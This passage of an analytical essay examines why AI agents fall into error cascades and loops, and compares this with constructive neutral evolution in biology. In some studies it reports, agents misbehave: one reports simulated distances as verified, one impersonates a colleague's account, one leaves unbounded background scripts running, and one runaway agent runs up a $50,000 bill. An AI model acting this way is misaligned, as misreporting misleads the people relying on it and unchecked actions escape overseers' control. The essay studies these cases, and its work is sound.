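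The HORIZON benchmark lengthens tasks in a controlled way and covers more than 3,100 runs in four domains. Success fell disproportionately as tasks got longer. On tasks with simulated robot arms, the GPT-5 variants succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest level, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the longer ones. If these levels stood for one, two, three and four equally hard and independent subtasks, success at the longest level would be about 74%, not 7.4%.

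So independence fails here too, but this drop is weak evidence for cascades. In the robot tasks, the model wrote its entire plan before the simulation carried it out, so it got no feedback on failed movements and could not build on them. The drop may instead have occurred because longer plans are harder to write, or because one bad movement spoils the rest.

HORIZON is more useful for its distinction between the length of a task and the length of a run. The length of a task is the smallest number of actions that would complete it, however many a particular agent uses. Buying headphones under a price limit might need only eight actions, but an agent could still take fifty, so the length of a failed run is weak evidence of how much planning went into it.

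### Evidence that the agents did not use

An early error can shape a whole run only if nothing corrects it along the way. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in failed runs had any means of finding out they were wrong. They had Claude read 95 such runs in full, nearly all by teams of cooperating agents, and record where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded if so.

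In the question-answering runs that make up most of the sample, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. The agents had this evidence but did not act on it in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

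No human checked a sample of these annotations, which is a serious gap, although the location of the error was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the question-answering runs. The sample also includes only failed runs. It leaves out agents that used the evidence and recovered, so 88% overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general. If the labels are roughly right, the study does show that many runs failed for some reason other than a lack of information.

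An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents' new plans changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

These agents tried one route after another, and a belief that survived each new plan is enough to explain why. Their behavior can easily look like determination, because we usually see purpose in someone who is blocked on one route and tries another toward the same end. To show that the agents had a goal, one would need to find that the new routes were better at achieving something.

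Wang and colleagues also describe an example from another collection that shows how little it takes to make a run long. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account gained the agent nothing, although taken alone it looks like impersonation, and in a different run it might have been. The 81 turns add no further evidence of impersonation, because they all follow from the agent's belief that Alex had received the message.

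### When errors die out

Errors do not always accumulate. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of two or three models and found that false and unsupported claims became less common. The models wrote on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. In the chains of three, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

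The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, made 7.3% worse, and left 21.3% unchanged. Some of the improvement came from deleting material, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Judging by the averages for each model, GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first and LLaMA-3-70B last in the main comparison's chains of three, so part of the drop could reflect the difference between those two models. A separate test used other orders. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two, compared with an average of about 0.418 when it wrote first. The same model therefore did better with earlier answers to work from, though the improvement was smaller than in the main comparison.

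Errors can lead to further errors even when the average falls. A chain that starts with an unusually bad answer may still end with a worse answer than other chains, even if every chain improves. But the result conflicts with any general rule that false claims grow as models pass text along. The likely reason is that the later models were revising an answer to a question that stayed the same. They could drop a false claim about black holes without having to change anything else, and they were often different models with different gaps in their knowledge.

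An agent partway through a task usually builds its next step on the earlier ones, and by then it may have changed the files it is working with. An agent that has spent ninety steps on a drifting clock could still go back and ask why the program prints the wrong date, but its next step is to finish the memo.

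## How reasoning models and agents fall into loops

The memo about the clock was new text, but other failing agents issue the same command or write the same sentence until something outside them ends the run. A loop here means repetition that adds no new information or progress. The mechanisms researchers have found are mundane, although a log that contains one database query 254 times can easily look like a record of obsession. These mechanisms are easiest to see in text generation, where tools and surroundings play no part.

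### Repeated text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave openly available reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

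How often a model loops depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the model gives option i a probability of p_i, then at temperature T it picks that option with probability

P_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigned to that option. Lower temperatures make the more likely options even more likely, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

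All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a "student" model trained on answers from a larger "teacher", looped in 30% of its answers, while the teacher looped in 4%. The student also looped more on harder problems, with loops on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest, and all but one of the other models showed a similar pattern.

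A student model that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, where the student's probabilities differ from those it was supposed to learn. The models that learned best looped less, whereas we would expect them to loop more if training had built up looping as a skill.

In one example, the student had to find a probability about pairing up twelve letters. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters until it was writing nothing else. The researchers gave the teacher the same text up to the start of the final loop. The teacher, also at temperature 0, made substantial progress without getting stuck, so that text did not make a loop inevitable.

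In another example, the student was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times.

### How circling becomes the likeliest step

Pipis and colleagues prove a short result that shows how a model can learn to circle from a teacher that hardly ever does. Suppose a teacher meets n kinds of situation equally often, and each kind has its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and goes back to the beginning with probability p. The student cannot tell the n kinds apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q_0 for going back, and q_1 to q_n for the possible next steps. Training adjusts these to make the teacher's choices as likely as possible, which means maximizing

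p log q_0 + ((1 − p)/n) (log q_1 + ... + log q_n)

while the probabilities add up to 1. The best the student can do is to match how often each action occurs overall, so q_0 = p and every other q_i = (1 − p)/n.

Suppose p = 0.3 and n = 5. The teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7, so at temperature 0 it always moves forward. The student also gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, but splits it evenly among five steps, so each gets 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the most likely single action. At temperature 0 the student goes back, arrives at the same point with the same probabilities, and goes back again. It would loop with as few as three possible steps, since each would get only about 0.23.

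Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but it doesn't require a dislike of risk. The student only has to divide its probability among several possible steps forward while the probability of going back stays concentrated on one step.

The formula for temperature shows how long such a loop would last if the student's probabilities stayed the same on every visit:

| Temperature | Chance of going back on one visit | Chance of going back ten times in a row |
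|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6 in a million |
| 0.5 | 48% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The same student with the same knowledge will therefore almost never circle ten times at one temperature and will always do so at another. We can't judge whether a long loop is too improbable to be an accident without knowing the temperature.

To check that real networks behave like this, Pipis and colleagues trained small ones on a kind of maze. A path leads from the start to a junction with five corridors, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, the walker moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The networks found it hard to learn which corridor to take. At temperature 0, they mostly shuttled between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.48% of mazes, although picking a corridor at random would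 have succeeded in 20%. With shorter corridors, the right choice was easier to learn and the looping disappeared, even though the training examples contained just as much going back. (The researchers later found an error in how they had trained these networks and retrained them, which changed some details but not the main conclusions.)

Loops also appeared when nothing was hard to learn. In a second version of the maze, the walker picked a corridor at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A network that learned this perfectly would give each corridor a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly uneven, and it tended to favor the same corridor when it returned to the start. At temperature 0, it always chose the most probable corridor, however small the difference. It entered its most visited corridor about 12 times per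 maze on average and found the goal in 44% of mazes.

The network's second choice, which it did not act on, also stayed the same between successive visits 60% of the time, which suggests that the network was not just copying its own earlier choice. The errors themselves seem to persist, which would explain why the student in the divisibility problem kept making the same mistake.

Loops tend to strengthen once they begin. Pipis and colleagues found that a model becomes more confident of the next token as it repeats a passage. They reproduced this in the first maze by adding training examples that shuttle endlessly between the start and the junction, at a rate of one in every thousand. This hardly affected the network's early steps, but after it had shuttled for a while, its probability of going back rose toward 1. Ordinary training text also contains some passages that repeat many times, so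 after ten copies of a sentence, it is reasonable to predict an eleventh.

Raising the temperature breaks most loops but does not correct what the model failed to learn. In a variant of the first maze where the walker sometimes tried wrong corridors, the network's walks at temperature 1 were still about 2.7 times as long as a perfect student's.

### Circling in meaning before wording

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops using 700 problems chosen to provoke them, including long division, square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguished numerical loops, where a model repeats a block of digits, from statement loops, where it repeats sentences.

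Statement loops usually start when the model gets stuck. The researchers grouped a model's sentences by its internal activity and found that it kept returning to the same few groups while its wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent during this stage, and the model gave them more weight when choosing its next token. Later, when the model was repeating itself word for word, it gave most weight to the very beginning of its context and to the most recent tokens, which were all repeats.

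A detector that monitored the network's internal activity predicted 64 to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, typically about 40 sentences before the literal repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34% of normal answers, so a model that seems to be looping often recovers.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which appears to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' data, the effect of size seems to depend on the kind of loop. Among Qwen models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, the rate of statement loops fell from 44.9% with 7 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 10.4% with 8 billion to 4.3% with 32 billion, but the rate of numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Two families are limited evidence, but a larger model may be better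 at finding a new idea without being better at getting out of a string of zeros.

### Repeated actions

An agent's loops often continue even though its tools return results from the outside world. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one exactly and returns the same observation. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked three times for the next unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had never marked that server as visited.

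With its full history in context, the small model Qwen3-8B fell into at least one loop in 29.0% of its runs on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that require many tool calls. Long-running agents often have to replace older history with a summary to save space, and when Qwen3-8B did this, the share rose to 57.3%.

To test why, Chen and colleagues made two versions of each of 300 summarized histories, one with the agent's latest completed call and one without it. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was included and 48.8% when it was missing. Without the record, nothing in the agent's context shows that it made the call, so it acts as though it hadn't. The repetition is visible only to someone reading the complete log.

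Forgetting doesn't explain all the repeated calls. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. With the filter, the agent proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it.

Under their broad definition, a single repeat anywhere in a run counts as a loop, even if it is a sensible check that happens to find nothing new. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had checked its vending machine inventory again and the goods had still not arrived, that would have counted as a loop, although Haiku needed to check again.

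*TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agents, defines looping more narrowly, based on the state of the environment. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that leaves it unchanged. An agent is looping only if it immediately repeats the same cycle. The Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeats, so an agent that moves left, right, left, right on a grid has a ratio of 50%.

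Some older, small models did very badly on this measure. Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its actions on repeated cycles in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2% in any of the five environments. *TIDE* reports that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but in FrozenLake the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model spent 37.7% of its actions on repeated cycles, against 32.0% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

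The ratio could also vary greatly between tasks for the same model. Phi-4-reasoning's was 1.4% in FrozenLake and 35.7% in WebShop, a simulated online store. This difference is easier to explain if loops appear wherever a model doesn't know what to do next than if the model has a general drive to repeat itself.

Large models also loop. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the CodeGym runs in which it looped and 12% of those in which it did not. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so the difference overstates the harm done by loops.

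### Programs with nothing to stop them

A model that repeats a request can keep a run going only if a program carries out the request and prompts the model for another. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agent programs that could do this without limit. Their tool traces how a program's model calls, tool calls and stored messages feed into one another, then checks whether anything, such as a maximum number of turns, is certain to end the cycle. It flagged 74 possible cases in 6,549 collections of agent code, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

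In one of the confirmed cases, the program calls a model and checks why it stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a web search, the program adds the request to the message history and calls the model again. This continues until the model makes no further request, with no limit on time or the number of searches. That is probably fine most of the time, because models usually do stop requesting searches. But if a model starts repeating its request, each repetition is added to the history and makes another repetition more likely.

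The study counts programs that could run forever rather than actual endless runs, and its tool may have missed some. But it shows that the length of a loop can depend on a line of code that a programmer left out. The automatic messages in Vending-Bench similarly kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet running long after it had declared its business dead.

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), by an engineer at the company Funnel, describes loops in a working system. Funnel had randomly assigned tasks on its internal data platform to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM issued a single database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, and the query succeeded every time. In one of those runs, the model was trying to get more data from a tool that only ever showed a 20-row preview.

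An error message might have prompted the agent to try something else, but this tool kept reporting success. Opus got past most such problems, so the choice of model mattered. But armincat also blames unclear tools, a lack of safeguards against repeated calls, and saved instructions that mentioned nonexistent tables.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a more expensive case, summarizing a report by Google's security company Mandiant. An accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 requests to other services in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) adds that the loop began with a corrupted empty value in a ledger. A formatting tool failed on the value, and the agent kept trying to correct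 the problem.

Churchill describes this as an agent that "tried too hard", but the speed suggests a more mechanical cause. Fifteen thousand requests an hour is more than four a second. At Funnel, a model call took 7.8 seconds on average with GLM and 18.1 with Opus, so an agent working one step at a time at GLM's speed would complete about 460 steps an hour. Unless the accounting agent's model was far faster, either many calls were running at once or ordinary code was sending most of the requests, and the requests did not come from 15,000 successive decisions to keep trying.

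People can also keep a loop going without realizing it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own email accounts, files and chat access for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

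The researchers then tried to produce such a loop on purpose. They asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. Next they asked it to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that file for signs of going stale. Ash wrote two background scripts with no end condition, announced that the setup was complete and moved on. The scripts kept running as ordinary software, without further input from a language model.

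A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did so for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages. The researchers treat this as a loop, but much of the exchange was new material, so it doesn't fit the narrower sense of repetition without new information. The exchange was also small, using about 60,000 tokens, only twice the maximum that Pipis and colleagues allowed for a single answer to a math problem.

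The instruction to reply with a question is enough to keep two agents talking indefinitely, and the researcher had started them off with a question about coordination, so nine days of conversation and a new protocol don't show that the agents had acquired a project of their own. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents very rarely used the scheduling tools to pursue goals independently and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own.

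### Useful habits and their side effects

Going back and trying again is often right. In the second maze, a walker who never returned from a dead end would usually fail. At temperatures above 0, the trained network returned from dead ends, tried other corridors and found the goal in about 99% of mazes. At temperature 0, the same network went down one corridor a dozen times, because it still returned from dead ends but its next choice did not vary.

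Circling in this maze nearly meets Tooby and Cosmides's standard for a byproduct, because the useful habit is known and has been shown to produce the loop. In real reasoning models, the obvious candidate for the useful habit is rechecking, where the model writes "Wait", expresses doubt about a result and works through it again. Training plausibly favors rechecking because it catches mistakes.

Duan and colleagues' figures support this for statement loops. They tested two Qwen3 models before and after the training that turned them into reasoning models. Statement loops rose from 1.7% to 10.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.2% to 5.4% in the 14-billion-parameter one, while numerical loops stayed close to 20% in both. The training therefore seems to have caused the increase in statement loops, which begin among many uses of "But" and "Wait". It changed many other things too, so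 the results are good evidence that these loops are a byproduct of the training, but weaker evidence that rechecking in particular is responsible.

Numerical loops need a different explanation because the models already had them. They are more likely a byproduct of learning to predict text, since a pattern that has repeated many times usually continues.

The idea that training makes agents persist is more speculative. An agent that earns a reward only for a finished task has little to gain by giving up, so training could easily favor another attempt over stopping to report a problem. None of these studies isolates that effect. Much apparent persistence also comes from programs that keep prompting the model for another step.

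If training had favored loops because they helped agents score well, removing them should lower the score. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the first non-repeating action it had taken later in the same run over the action it had repeated. The training used no information about which runs had succeeded. The share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the same method cut loops from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%. The training must have changed other behavior too, but it's hard to see how the loops could have been helping.

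Rechecking may be an adaptation in Sober's sense, selected in training because it catches mistakes. That could explain why a model repeats a query at all, but it does not show that training selected for a 254th repetition after 253 successes, which catches no mistakes. The number of repetitions also does not make the loop intricate, because a single line describes it completely.

If Funnel had trained its agent to make as many successful tool calls as possible, 254 successful queries would have scored very well, and we should suspect that training had favored the loop. But armincat's account gives no sign of such training. The agent with the 20-row preview was trying to get more rows, and repeating the query could not produce any.

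## How living things become intricate without selection for it

A loop can run for hours, but it is too simple to resemble an eye, whose many different parts depend on one another. Pinker and Bloom credited structures like the eye to natural selection partly because no other known process could account for them. Biologists know of another process that can account for some of the machinery inside cells. It adds parts to a working system and makes them indispensable without making the system work any better.

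### Constructive neutral evolution

The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described this process in 1999 and called it constructive neutral evolution. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, explain that "constructive" refers to an increase in complexity, meaning more kinds of parts or more interactions among them. "Neutral" means that the changes spread by chance and not because they help. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, illustrate the process with two proteins, A and B:

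1. B happens to stick to A. B has its own job in the cell, and this contact does nothing useful.
2. A mutation deforms A so that it could no longer work alone. Selection would normally remove the mutation, but B holds A in a working shape, so the organism is no worse off.
3. The mutation spreads through the population by chance, through genetic drift.
4. A now needs B. Selection removes any new mutation that destroys B or stops it from sticking to A.
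5. Further damage to A accumulates, because B masks that too, and a return to the original A becomes unlikely.

Selection acts in step 4, but only by removing versions that fail. A more complicated version doesn't outcompete a simpler one at any step.

Drift can spread a mutation even if it does slight harm. As Palazzo and Kejiou (2022) explain in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, a mutation behaves as if it were neutral when

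|s| < 1/N_e

Here s is the proportion by which the mutation changes the average number of offspring, and N_e is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed at random. N_e is about 10,000 for humans, so whether a mutation spreads or disappears depends on chance if it changes the number of offspring by less than about 0.01%.

Step 5 follows from there being more ways to damage A than to restore it. Suppose that one mutation would restore A and twenty others would damage it further, all equally likely and all harmless while B is present. The restoring mutation has only a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, and after one more damaging mutation A needs two repairs instead of one. Biologists call this a ratchet, though it makes reversal improbable rather than impossible.

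### RNA editing

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA and then reads the copy. In *Trypanosoma brucei*, a single-celled parasite, many of the copies made in the mitochondria (the compartments that supply the cell's energy) are unreadable at first. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit report that the cell repairs them with over 1,000 guide RNAs and 70 proteins, which insert or delete the letter U at more than 3,000 places. The repaired copies produce ordinary proteins that the parasite's ancestors made without these repairs.

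In the neutral account, the ability to edit RNA came before the damage to the genes. Some enzymes with other jobs happened to be able to edit RNA, and once they could correct many places in many copies, damage to the genes no longer mattered. Small deletions are more common than small insertions, so the genes kept losing letters until the parasite could not live without editing. In the alternative account, the genes broke first and selection then favored a repair system. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe one version of this, in which a temporary shortage of oxygen hid the harm from mitochondrial mutations while they accumulated.

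In *Can transcriptome size and off-target effects explain the contrasting evolution of mitochondrial and nuclear RNA editing*, Sloan (2025) points out a problem with the repair account. A mutation harmful enough to create strong pressure for editing is unlikely to become common in the first place. The oxygen shortage gets around this but requires an extra assumption. Editing is also widespread in land plants, whose mitochondria mutate slowly and so have less need of repair.

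Sloan proposes that this kind of editing keeps appearing in mitochondria and not in the cell nucleus because mitochondria have few genes, so an editing protein has few wrong targets. Two proteins from a moss edit just three sites in its mitochondria, but when researchers put them elsewhere, they also edited about 100 wrong sites in bacteria and about 1,000 in RNA from the nuclei of moss and human cells. This helps explain where an editing system could survive, but not how one began. For the trypanosomes, Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues concede that the neutral account relies more on logical argument than on direct evidence.

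### The fungal proton pump

The evidence is better where researchers have rebuilt the ancestral parts and tested them. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues did this for a pump that keeps compartments of the cell acidic by moving protons across membranes (*Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, 2012). The pump contains a ring that, in animals, is made of two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi the ring has a third kind, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing.

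Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one gene that duplicated at least 800 million years ago or so. Finnigan and colleagues compared 139 modern sequences to infer what the proteins looked like before and after the duplication, then synthesized the ancient genes and put them into yeast that lacked the modern ones. Yeast without a working pump cannot grow when there is a lot of calcium around, which makes the test easy to read:

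| Protein missing from the yeast | With the ancestor from before the duplication | With early Vma3 | With early Vma11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vma3 | Grows | Grows | Does not grow |
| Vma11 | Grows | Does not grow | Grows |
| Both | Grows partly | Does not grow fully | Does not grow fully |

Yeast that lacked Vma3 and Vma11 grew fully when it had both early proteins. The ancestral ring, made of only two kinds of protein, also restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern ones. The third protein therefore added no ability that this test could detect.

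It became necessary because of where each protein can sit. The ancestor could sit on either side of Vma16. After the duplication, one copy lost the ability to sit on one side and the second lost an ability needed on the opposite side, so a complete ring now requires both. One historical mutation from each line was enough to reproduce most of these losses. The first stopped the ancestor from doing Vma3's job, and the second greatly weakened its ability to do Vma11's. "Complexity increased because protein functions were lost, not gained," Joe Thornton, the study's senior author, says in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity*.

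Finnigan and colleagues thought the ring had six members, but yeast rings have ten, in a ratio of 8:1:1, according to a later paper, *Structural and Functional Diversity of Two ATP-Driven Plant Proton Pumps*. This correction hardly affects the argument, which depends on which proteins can be neighbors. Complexity may also evolve fairly easily in this way, since *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the fungal one.

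It is less clear whether the change was strictly neutral. Finnigan and colleagues found no evidence of new functions, but they allow that specialization may have improved fitness. An advantage of 0.01% would be far too small to detect from growth on a plate, yet selection could act on it in any population with an N_e well above 10,000. The experiment does show that losses alone are enough to make a third part necessary.

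*Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition* (Chou, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) describes another test, which Després and colleagues carried out on a yeast enzyme that works as a pair of identical copies. Després's team made nearly every possible single change to the enzyme, picked out the versions that no longer worked on their own, and combined these two at a time. At least 207 combinations worked, and none gave the yeast an advantage over the original pair. The enzyme could therefore come to need two different parts by many neutral routes. However, although the gene has duplicated several times in nature, no known yeast lineage depends on a mixed pair.

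### What biologists still dispute

Most of the other proposed examples remain speculative, as Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge, and the theory is still mostly verbal and lacks the mathematics to predict how often the process occurs. Neutral and adaptive steps can also follow each other. In the evolution of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, the first step from single proteins to pairs may have been neutral, while the next step, from pairs to groups of four, brought immediate benefits.

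The spliceosome, which cuts unwanted stretches called introns out of RNA, shows how hard it can be to tell whether intricacy arose through selection. It consists of five RNAs and over a hundred proteins, yet it descends from introns that cut themselves out. Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, favor a mostly neutral origin, with some role for selection. They question the usual adaptive explanations, such as greater precision and the ability to make several proteins from one gene, because the spliceosome seems to be less efficient and precise than self-splicing introns, and organisms fully exploited the other benefits only much later. Yeast and some other organisms have since lost many of the spliceosome's parts, apparently because selection favored streamlining, so the buildup of complexity can be reversed.

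Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, raise a related doubt about earlier simulations, which had suggested that neutral changes within a protein soon become harmful to reverse because other parts of the protein change around them. Those simulations used a statistical model fitted to families of proteins with very different jobs, so they permitted changes that a protein with one particular job would probably not tolerate. When Schmelkin and colleagues excluded such changes, little of the effect remained. They conclude that strong cases of the effect in nature probably reflect a history that was not neutral, including adaptation. Their work concerns changes within a single protein, not the addition of new parts, so it doesn't undermine the proton pump example, but it is evidence against assuming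 that neutral changes generally become hard to reverse.

### Bees and beetles

Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit extend the idea from molecules to animal behavior. Their main example is the ritual that stingless bees perform before the queen lays an egg. In one species the workers bow while the queen taps them on the head, then tremble, dash in and out of the cell and fill it with food. One worker lays an egg, which the queen eats before laying her own. Related species have quite different rituals, and a queen placed among workers of another species often still lays, so many of the details seem unnecessary.

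In the proposed history, workers at first only touch the queen with their antennae to signal that a cell is ready, and this makes her strongly inclined to lay. A mutation then causes workers to dart at her. Darting would normally risk a fight, but a queen in this state ignores it, so the mutation can spread by drift, and other odd movements can follow in the same way. In this account, the antennal signal becomes more important because it now also prevents fights, but the darting never becomes necessary.

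Burying beetles are a better example of dependence. Larvae of one species generally die without fluid from their parents' mouths, even when fed liquefied meat, while larvae of some other species can survive without their parents. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit suggest that parents happened to leave digestive fluid on the carcass their larvae ate, which masked mutations that weakened the larvae. In experiments, removing parental care quickly eliminated much genetic variation, as expected if care had been masking harmful mutations.

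All this evidence is indirect. One possible objection, also raised in the paper, is that whole behaviors use more energy than contacts between molecules, so fewer of them are neutral. Another study cited in the paper compared evolutionary models for 13 features of animal signals, such as the length of a frog's call. For seven of them, a neutral model fit better than any of the several adaptive models tested. That is more than expected by chance, but drift could make signals simpler as well as more complex, so a good fit doesn't show that a ratchet was operating.

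### Necessary but not selected for

The proton pump shows that interdependent parts can accumulate without selection for intricacy. For this reason, Palazzo and Kejiou want biologists to treat neutral evolution, together with the imprecision of cell chemistry and biases in mutation, as the null hypothesis they must reject before calling a trait an adaptation. Interdependence is less surprising without selection under that hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence of selection. The case that selection shaped the eye still holds because it doesn't rest on interdependence alone. Complex eyes also see better than simple ones, as a researcher says in *Molecular time travel* (2020), from the Max Planck Institute in Marburg.

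The pump also shows that a removal experiment cannot by itself prove that selection built a part for what it does now. The pump fails if a biologist deletes Vma11, but the ancestral pump worked without it. Selection preserves Vma11 today because losing it is harmful, and Palazzo and Kejiou would count that as a function. Under Sober's definition, however, whether Vma11 is an adaptation depends on why it became common. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) describes the same pattern on a larger scale, with selection preserving elaborate protein structures that serve no purpose. Williams's rule against calling every effect a function therefore applies even to effects that an organism cannot do without.

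*Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) simulates the evolution of teams of characters in a simple combat game, in which genes fix each character's list of moves. Evolution began with one character that already earned the maximum score. Each reproduction had a 1% chance of adding a character and a 1% chance of removing one, and Walsh discarded any offspring that scored lower than its parent. A bigger team could not score higher, yet under most conditions teams accumulated characters whose removal would lower the team's score.

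In some versions, characters could injure their teammates. There, removing one character sometimes lowered the score by more than the maximum score itself. The game went on longer without that character, and the others began to hit one another. Those harmful moves had accumulated unnoticed because the game had always ended before anyone made them. Judged by its removal, the character seems to contribute more than the whole team achieves, when much of what it does is hide the others' faults. (The ratchet was not universal. In most conditions, teams under this kind of selection ended up with fewer characters than teams under no selection at all.)

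### The comparison with agents

An agent's code can become intricate in a similar way. Suppose an agent writes a small helper that removes stray spaces from file names, just for tidiness. Later it writes five pieces of code that add stray spaces by mistake. The helper masks every mistake, so the checks pass and the mistakes stay in the code. Deleting the helper now breaks the program in five places, and someone who sees this may conclude that the agent designed everything around it. Removal tests on agents therefore need the same caution. The program came to depend on the helper by accident. Like selection in step 4, the checks rejected programs that failed but did not favor more complicated ones.

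The mechanism is different in an agent run, though, because a run has no population, inheritance or drift. An agent's mistake is in the file as soon as the agent writes it, while a mutation has to spread through many organisms over generations, so effective population size (N_e) has no counterpart. Mutations also arise regardless of their effects, whereas a model generates its next words based on everything in its context. An agent might notice the helper and rely on it deliberately, in which case the dependence would be planned. An agent can also throw the program away and start again, which no lineage can do. Walsh warns against generalizing even from the simulated teams to people, because the characters follow fixed lists of moves and are more like proteins than anything that reasons.

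Constructive neutral evolution also needs a function that keeps working throughout, because otherwise selection has nothing to preserve. The program with the helper has such a function, but the investigation of the drifting clock does not. Its memo depended on the drift rates, which depended on the sampling script, but the program printed the wrong date from beginning to end.

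## Measuring complexity against a stated function

Calling the clock investigation "complex" may mean that it has many steps, that it takes a lot of detail to describe, or that it achieves something few other runs would. Only the third kind of complexity is evidence of optimization. These meanings are easy to confuse in a real run, so it helps to start with an agent simple enough for exact calculation.

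### Loops, noise and description length

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at every step. One run repeats a single action 1,000 times, and another consists of 1,000 actions drawn at random. The runs are equally long, but the repetitive one is much easier to describe. A sequence's description length is the number of bits in its shortest complete description, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Mathematicians usually take the description to be a computer program that outputs the sequence, and they call the length of the shortest such program the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

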